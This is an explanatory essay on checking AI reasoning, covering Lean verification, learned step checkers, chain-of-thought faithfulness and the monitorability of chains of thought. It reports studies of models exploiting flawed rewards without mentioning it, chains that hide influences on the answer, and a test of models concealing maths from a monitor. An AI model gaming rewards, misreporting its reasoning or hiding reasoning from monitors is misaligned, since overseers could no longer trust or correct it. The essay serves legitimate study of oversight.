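Google DeepMind's proof of a case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, from early December, used several agents from the start. The conjecture, from 1984, predicts statistics of class groups, which measure how far a number system departs from unique factorization into primes. DeepMind proved that for imaginary quadratic fields, the average size of one part of the class group, the 5-torsion subgroup, is exactly 2. According to a Chinese news report, 新智元's *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026), two multi-agent systems running on an internal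 version of Gemini 4, Cogentic and Aletheia2, worked with one human, the mathematician Carlo Pagano. Cogentic then wrote the main theorems of this paper and a companion paper in Lean, with their proofs. It added no axioms of its own, which matters because an added axiom could assume the result being proved.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November relied on Lean even more heavily. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) describes how Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic who worked with Claude, released the proof as Lean code with a four-page note and no ordinary paper. Nobody can carefully read 17 million lines, so confidence in the proof depends on the programs that check it.

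Those programs can have bugs. Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer, writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that AI models became good at finding bugs that year, and that people discovered a short burst of them in Lean's kernel and other checkers. Developers already recommended running a proof through several independent checkers, reasoning that a bug in one would probably not be in another. Breitner wrote con-leche, a checker with a formal proof of its own correctness, and mathematicians used it on the Riemann proof. He had not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone had asked it to.

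Proofs that aren't checked in Lean can also be wrong. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, notes that about 45% of the 722 mathematics papers OpenAI released in October came with some Lean code. OpenAI later retracted three of the papers without Lean code because of a sign error, the kind of small mistake that Lean catches.

### Checkers that learn from examples

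Most reasoning is not in a formal language, so researchers have trained models to judge steps written in ordinary language. The best-known early work is *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), by Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI. People labelled about 800,000 steps in a model's solutions to competition maths problems. The researchers then trained a checker to estimate the probability that each step was correct, and multiplied these probabilities to score the whole solution. If nine steps score 0.98 and one scores 0.3, the solution scores about 0.25.

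Researchers generated up to 1,860 solutions to each problem and used a checker that grades each step to pick one. It picked a correct solution for 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for a checker trained only on whether final answers were right and 69.6% for a majority vote. Checking steps was clearly better, but it only helped choose among finished solutions and didn't fix errors in them.

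Later tests measured how well checkers could find the first wrong step in a solution. On ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 maths solutions from late 2024, GPT-4o scored 61.9 out of 100 and the reasoning model o1-mini scored 87.9. The score balances finding errors against accepting correct solutions. In early 2025, one of the best specialized checkers, a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters, scored 78.3, lower than o1-mini, a general reasoning model. The strongest models of late 2026 are very likely more accurate, but these scores don't show by how much.

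A checker's accuracy on a benchmark can also be misleading, because its value depends on how often the model is right. Suppose a checker accepts every correct solution and 1% of wrong ones. If the model solves half of its problems, 99% of the solutions that pass are correct. If it solves only 1 in 1,000, that share falls to 9%. Retrying until a solution passes does not help, because that solution still has only a 9% chance of being correct. A learned checker is therefore weakest on very hard problems, where people would most like to use one.

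Training against a flawed checker makes this worse, because the model learns to produce whatever passes. Gao, Schulman and Hilton tested this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), using a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgment and training a smaller one to imitate it. As they optimized a model against the smaller reward model, its score kept improving, but the large reward model's score rose at first and then fell. DeepSeek avoided learned checkers in the reasoning part of R1's training partly because of this danger. DeepSeek also found it hard to define a single step in general reasoning and to decide whether an intermediate step was right.

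DeepSeek returned to the problem in DeepSeekMath-V2 (late 2025), which has a model grade proofs written in ordinary language. A grader can get its reward by giving a bad proof a low mark for invented reasons, so DeepSeek trained another model to check whether the flaws the grader reported were real. This makes the grader harder to fool, but it is still one trained model checking another, without the guarantee that Lean gives.

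### What can't a checker catch?

Many tasks have no reliable checker. A business plan, a historical argument or a forecast may prove wrong only years later, if ever. Someone can check the sums in a business plan and the quotations in an essay, but the serious mistakes may be in the assumptions. Software is easier to check because developers can run tests, though a program can pass every test and still fail in a case nobody thought to include. Without a reliable checker, a vote among models mostly measures whether they agree.

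Even in formal mathematics, a checker can approve a correct proof of the wrong statement. Sonny's *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not* demonstrates this with seven tiny Lean files that all appear to compile. Five seem to prove that 2 + 2 = 5, and in one, the number 1 counts as prime. Listing the assumptions exposes two of the tricks, and rechecking the proof with the kernel exposes another. The remaining three tricks change the meaning of a definition or a type. They pass every automatic check, including a separate checker, and only a person who reads the statement and its definitions will notice them.

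The refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis show how this problem can arise without any trickery. Both Lean proofs measured running time on a theoretical machine, while the papers referred to a model of an ordinary computer. In November, Carlos Toledo, an independent researcher who worked with Claude, reported machine checks that close this gap for both companies' results, although some connecting steps are still in prose. He wrote that whether Lean's definition of the hypothesis matches the textbook one is still a matter of interpretation and has not been proved.

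That reading can be short because Anthropic put its formal statement in a short file so that people could compare it with the paper. Another volunteer, Totó Busnello, has read both companies' statements by hand.

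## Does the written chain show how the problem was solved?

The written chain only partly shows how the model solved the problem. It can be a sound argument for the answer and still be incomplete, because models often leave out things that influenced them. Experiments also show that parts of the text affect the answer, and models still seem to need the text for long problems. The strongest models of late 2026 can solve more problems without writing anything down than earlier models could, so more of their decomposition may happen where nobody can read it.

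### Valid steps and real causes

Checking a chain line by line can show whether its argument is valid, but not whether the model used those steps to reach its answer. Researchers use "faithfulness" to mean how closely a chain reflects the computation behind the answer.

In early 2025, Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway in the network estimated the sum while another computed its last digit exactly, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked how it had got 95, the model's reply described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. That method is valid, but the model had not used it to get the answer.

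A written chain can also contain an error and still be what the model used to reach its answer, as when Zhu and colleagues altered a carried digit in a multiplication.

For some purposes only validity matters. For example, a proof that Lean accepts is just as good if the model found it in a different way from the one its written chain describes. Faithfulness matters to someone who wants to know whether the same method will work on the next problem, or whether the model acted for a reason it did not write down.

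### Hints that models used but did not mention

Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) summarizes how Yanda Chen and colleagues tested whether chains of thought are faithful. They asked models multiple-choice questions twice, once normally and once with a hint, such as a remark that a professor favors option A. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had almost certainly influenced it, so a faithful chain would mention the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chains mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. The chains that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

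Reinforcement learning on harder problems made Claude's chains more faithful at first, but the improvement soon levelled off. The researchers also trained models on tasks with a flaw that let them earn points for wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw more than 99% of the time, but in most of the tasks they mentioned it in fewer than 2% of their chains.

Using a hint takes very little computation, so these results show that a model can omit a simple influence on its answer from its written chain, but not that it can hide a long calculation.

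A model's written reasoning can also be unfaithful when nobody has planted a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes tests with pairs of questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?" Some models systematically answered yes to both, or no to both, with a plausible argument each time. The models were probably biased towards yes or no and wrote arguments to justify that answer. The rate was up to 13% for models in commercial use, but only 0.37% for R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning switched on.

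Those low rates are consistent with the hint test results, because the two tests measure different things. The paired questions reveal a bias only when it leads to a contradiction, while the hint test covers only cases where the researchers already know what changed the answer.

A similar problem remains in GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which researchers change part of the prompt and use a second model, the monitor, to judge from the chain whether the change affected the answer. In one set of health questions, adding a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its chains contained reasons that seemed unrelated to that opinion. However, Astra's final answers acknowledged the influence more often than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

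### Which sentences steer the answer?

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) measured how much each sentence in a chain affects the final answer. They stopped a chain just before a sentence and had the model continue from there many times, usually producing a different sentence in its place. They then compared the final answers with those the model reached when it kept the original sentence.

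In one problem, a model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Its reasoning was leading to 20, because each of the five digits corresponds to four binary digits. Then it wrote that it could convert the number to decimal instead. That sentence contains no calculation, but it made the correct answer, 19, much more likely. The conversion gives 419,430, which lies between 2¹⁸ and 2¹⁹ and so has 19 binary digits. The count of 20 is one too high because the first 6 is 0110 in binary, and the leading zero does not count.

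Sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier one generally had the largest effects, and sentences that carried out calculations had smaller ones. The calculations may still have been necessary, because a model will probably redo a sum that has been removed but may not recover a removed idea. The study used smaller open models and a limited number of maths problems. It is still good evidence that the way a model splits a problem in writing affects the rest of the chain, although a sentence can have this effect without describing the computation that produced it.

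An older approach tries to make a model's answer depend more on its written reasoning. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2023) had a model divide a question into sub-questions, answer each one in a separate context, and combine the answers. They tested faithfulness partly by cutting the reasoning short or adding mistakes to it. If the final answer stays the same after such a change, the model probably wasn't relying on the text.

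Answering each sub-question in a separate context made the reasoning more faithful overall than an ordinary chain of thought, partly because each context leaves out cues in the original question that favor a particular answer. But it also made the answers less accurate. These results predate reasoning models, so the size of the trade-off may be quite different now.

### Are traces reasoning?

Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes the science as far from settled. It contrasts Apple's criticism of reasoning models with their gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The medals show that the models can solve hard problems, but not what role the written chain played in solving them.

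The position paper *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) objects to the term "reasoning trace", which it says implies that the text resembles the steps a person would take and lets users see how the model thinks. The paper calls the metaphor dangerous because it misleads people about what the models are and how to use them.

Some of the best evidence that a written chain need not show how the problem was solved comes from *Beyond Semantics* (Stechly, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2025), which trained small transformers to write out a search before giving a route through a maze. Models trained on traces from unrelated mazes did about as well as those trained on correct traces, and sometimes better on unfamiliar kinds of maze. In that experiment, the unrelated traces helped even though their apparent meaning had nothing to do with the problem.

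*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) gives the main argument that the written chain can show how a problem was solved. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so a long enough series of dependent steps has to pass through the chain of thought, which serves as the working memory that complex plans need.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to. The second argument shows that a model must write something down, but not that the words carry their ordinary meaning, because the model could in principle store its results in a private code. So the disagreement is partly about whether models do this.

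OpenAI tested whether two models, Astra and Sol, could secretly solve a maths problem while doing a software task. The models had to put the answer in their code without a monitor noticing. The problems normally took Astra 1,000 to 32,000 tokens each. Astra could solve some of them alongside the software task, but a monitor that saw the whole record always noticed the maths.

OpenAI concludes that Astra probably can't conceal complex reasoning in unrelated text. This result makes a private code unlikely for such problems, and is more relevant to frontier models than results from small transformers on maze problems. But the monitor also had access to the model's actions and was set up to look for irrelevant maths, so the test does not show that every important step appeared in readable form.

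### What can a model solve without writing?

When a problem is short enough, a model doesn't have to write out its reasoning to solve it. In one of OpenAI's examples, the prompt asked Astra which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told it to think about anything else. Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and dust in the air in its chain of thought, then answered correctly. This is an extreme case but an easy one, because recalling a name takes little work.

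The UK's AI Security Institute tested harder problems before Astra's release. It measured how long a competition maths problem takes people when a model solves such problems half the time without a chain of thought. The institute and OpenAI also measured how well the models follow instructions about the form of their chains, such as avoiding certain words:

| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
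|---|---|---|
| Maths horizon without a chain | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
| Follows instructions about its chain (institute's test) | 48% | 93% |
| The same, in chains of 750–1,250 tokens (OpenAI's test) | 16.1% | 60.9% |

The institute warns that the 30.9 minutes may be inflated because Astra may have seen some of the problems or their solutions in training. Users also can't switch off Astra's reasoning completely, so the figure describes what the model can do rather than how it normally works. Still, in ordinary use at medium effort, Astra's chains are much shorter than Sol's, and more of them are empty or nearly empty. OpenAI attributes most of the loss in what monitors can detect to these shorter, less informative chains. Most of the gap disappears when the chains are longer.

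The chains that remain are also harder to read. The institute found that Astra's writing is more compressed than that of earlier models and has more unclear phrases, although readers can generally still follow its reasoning.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) examines what affects how well a chain shows a model's reasoning. Models that predict text better before any reasoning training can do more without a chain, and some changes to the architecture have the same effect. Researchers measure this prediction by perplexity, and lower perplexity means better prediction. A model with a perplexity of 8 is on average as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can also give a model more control over what its chain contains.

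OpenAI calls these abilities imperfect proxies for how well people can monitor a model, but expects monitoring through the chain to become harder as models improve. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, reports a strong correlation between perplexity and ability without a chain, and urges all the leading companies to publish both figures. If the link holds, the problem will be hard to avoid, because lower perplexity is a central aim of training a language model. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) also reports that several properties that allow people to monitor models are weakening.

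### Recurrent depth

Recurrent depth, also called a looped transformer, is the architectural change that has drawn the most attention. An ordinary transformer passes each token's hidden state, the list of numbers that represents the token inside the network, through every layer once. A looped transformer sends it back through some or all of the same layers before producing the next token.

Raschka explains this with Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open model with 22 layers:

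1. The hidden states pass through layers 1 to 22.
2. The results go back into layer 1 and pass through all 22 layers again.
3. The model uses the results of the second pass to choose the next token.

This gives the model 44 layers' worth of computation while storing weights for only 22, so it saves memory for the weights but not computation. Some designs use more loops, or vary the number from token to token. In one experimental model, scores on a test of everyday common sense mostly levelled off after about eight loops, while maths and programming kept improving with more.

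The publication The Information reported shortly before Astra's release that the model uses recurrent depth. OpenAI has not officially confirmed this, but Raschka considers it very likely. Kahn (2026) writes in *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step* that OpenAI researchers said the company had limited the technique to keep the model's reasoning legible. Several safety experts told him they worried less about Astra than about the precedent, since other companies might use many more loops.

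Raschka points out that looping adds computation before each token, just as extra ordinary layers do, and that the model can still write out its chain of thought. A looped model may need fewer written steps, but so may any stronger model. For example, GPT-5.6 Luna uses 80% more tokens than the larger Sol at similar performance, yet few people would conclude that Sol's reasoning is hidden.

Astra also seems to do little looping. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the depth of its computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Doubling the depth doubles the number of operations a model can do in a row before it writes a token, while a chain of 1,000 tokens can multiply that number by about 1,000. Looping on this scale can't replace a long chain, though hundreds of loops per token might.

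Pachocki added that the chain of thought is becoming less useful for monitoring for reasons that don't depend on architecture. OpenAI's November study, which he co-authored, found that architecture can contribute. These claims can both be true, because lower perplexity would make the chain less useful for monitoring even if no company used loops.

### Splits that nobody writes down

A model that solves a half-hour maths problem without a written chain may still divide it into sub-problems that a reader can't see. It may work out intermediate results in its hidden states, as Claude did with the two parts of 36 + 59.

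The number of written steps is an increasingly poor measure of how finely a model splits a problem. A newer model may write four steps where an older one wrote twelve because it found a shorter method, or because it did the other eight internally. Readers can't tell which from the text alone. Estimates of step accuracy have the same weakness, since one written step may contain several unwritten ones.

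Step-by-step checking also becomes harder, because a checker can't examine a sub-problem that never appears and can only judge whether each line follows from the last. One remedy is to ask the model afterwards for a complete solution, which a person or program can check in full to establish that the answer is right. But this solution is a new argument for the answer, and it may leave out how the model found it, as o1-preview's explanation of the cipher left out the failed attempts.
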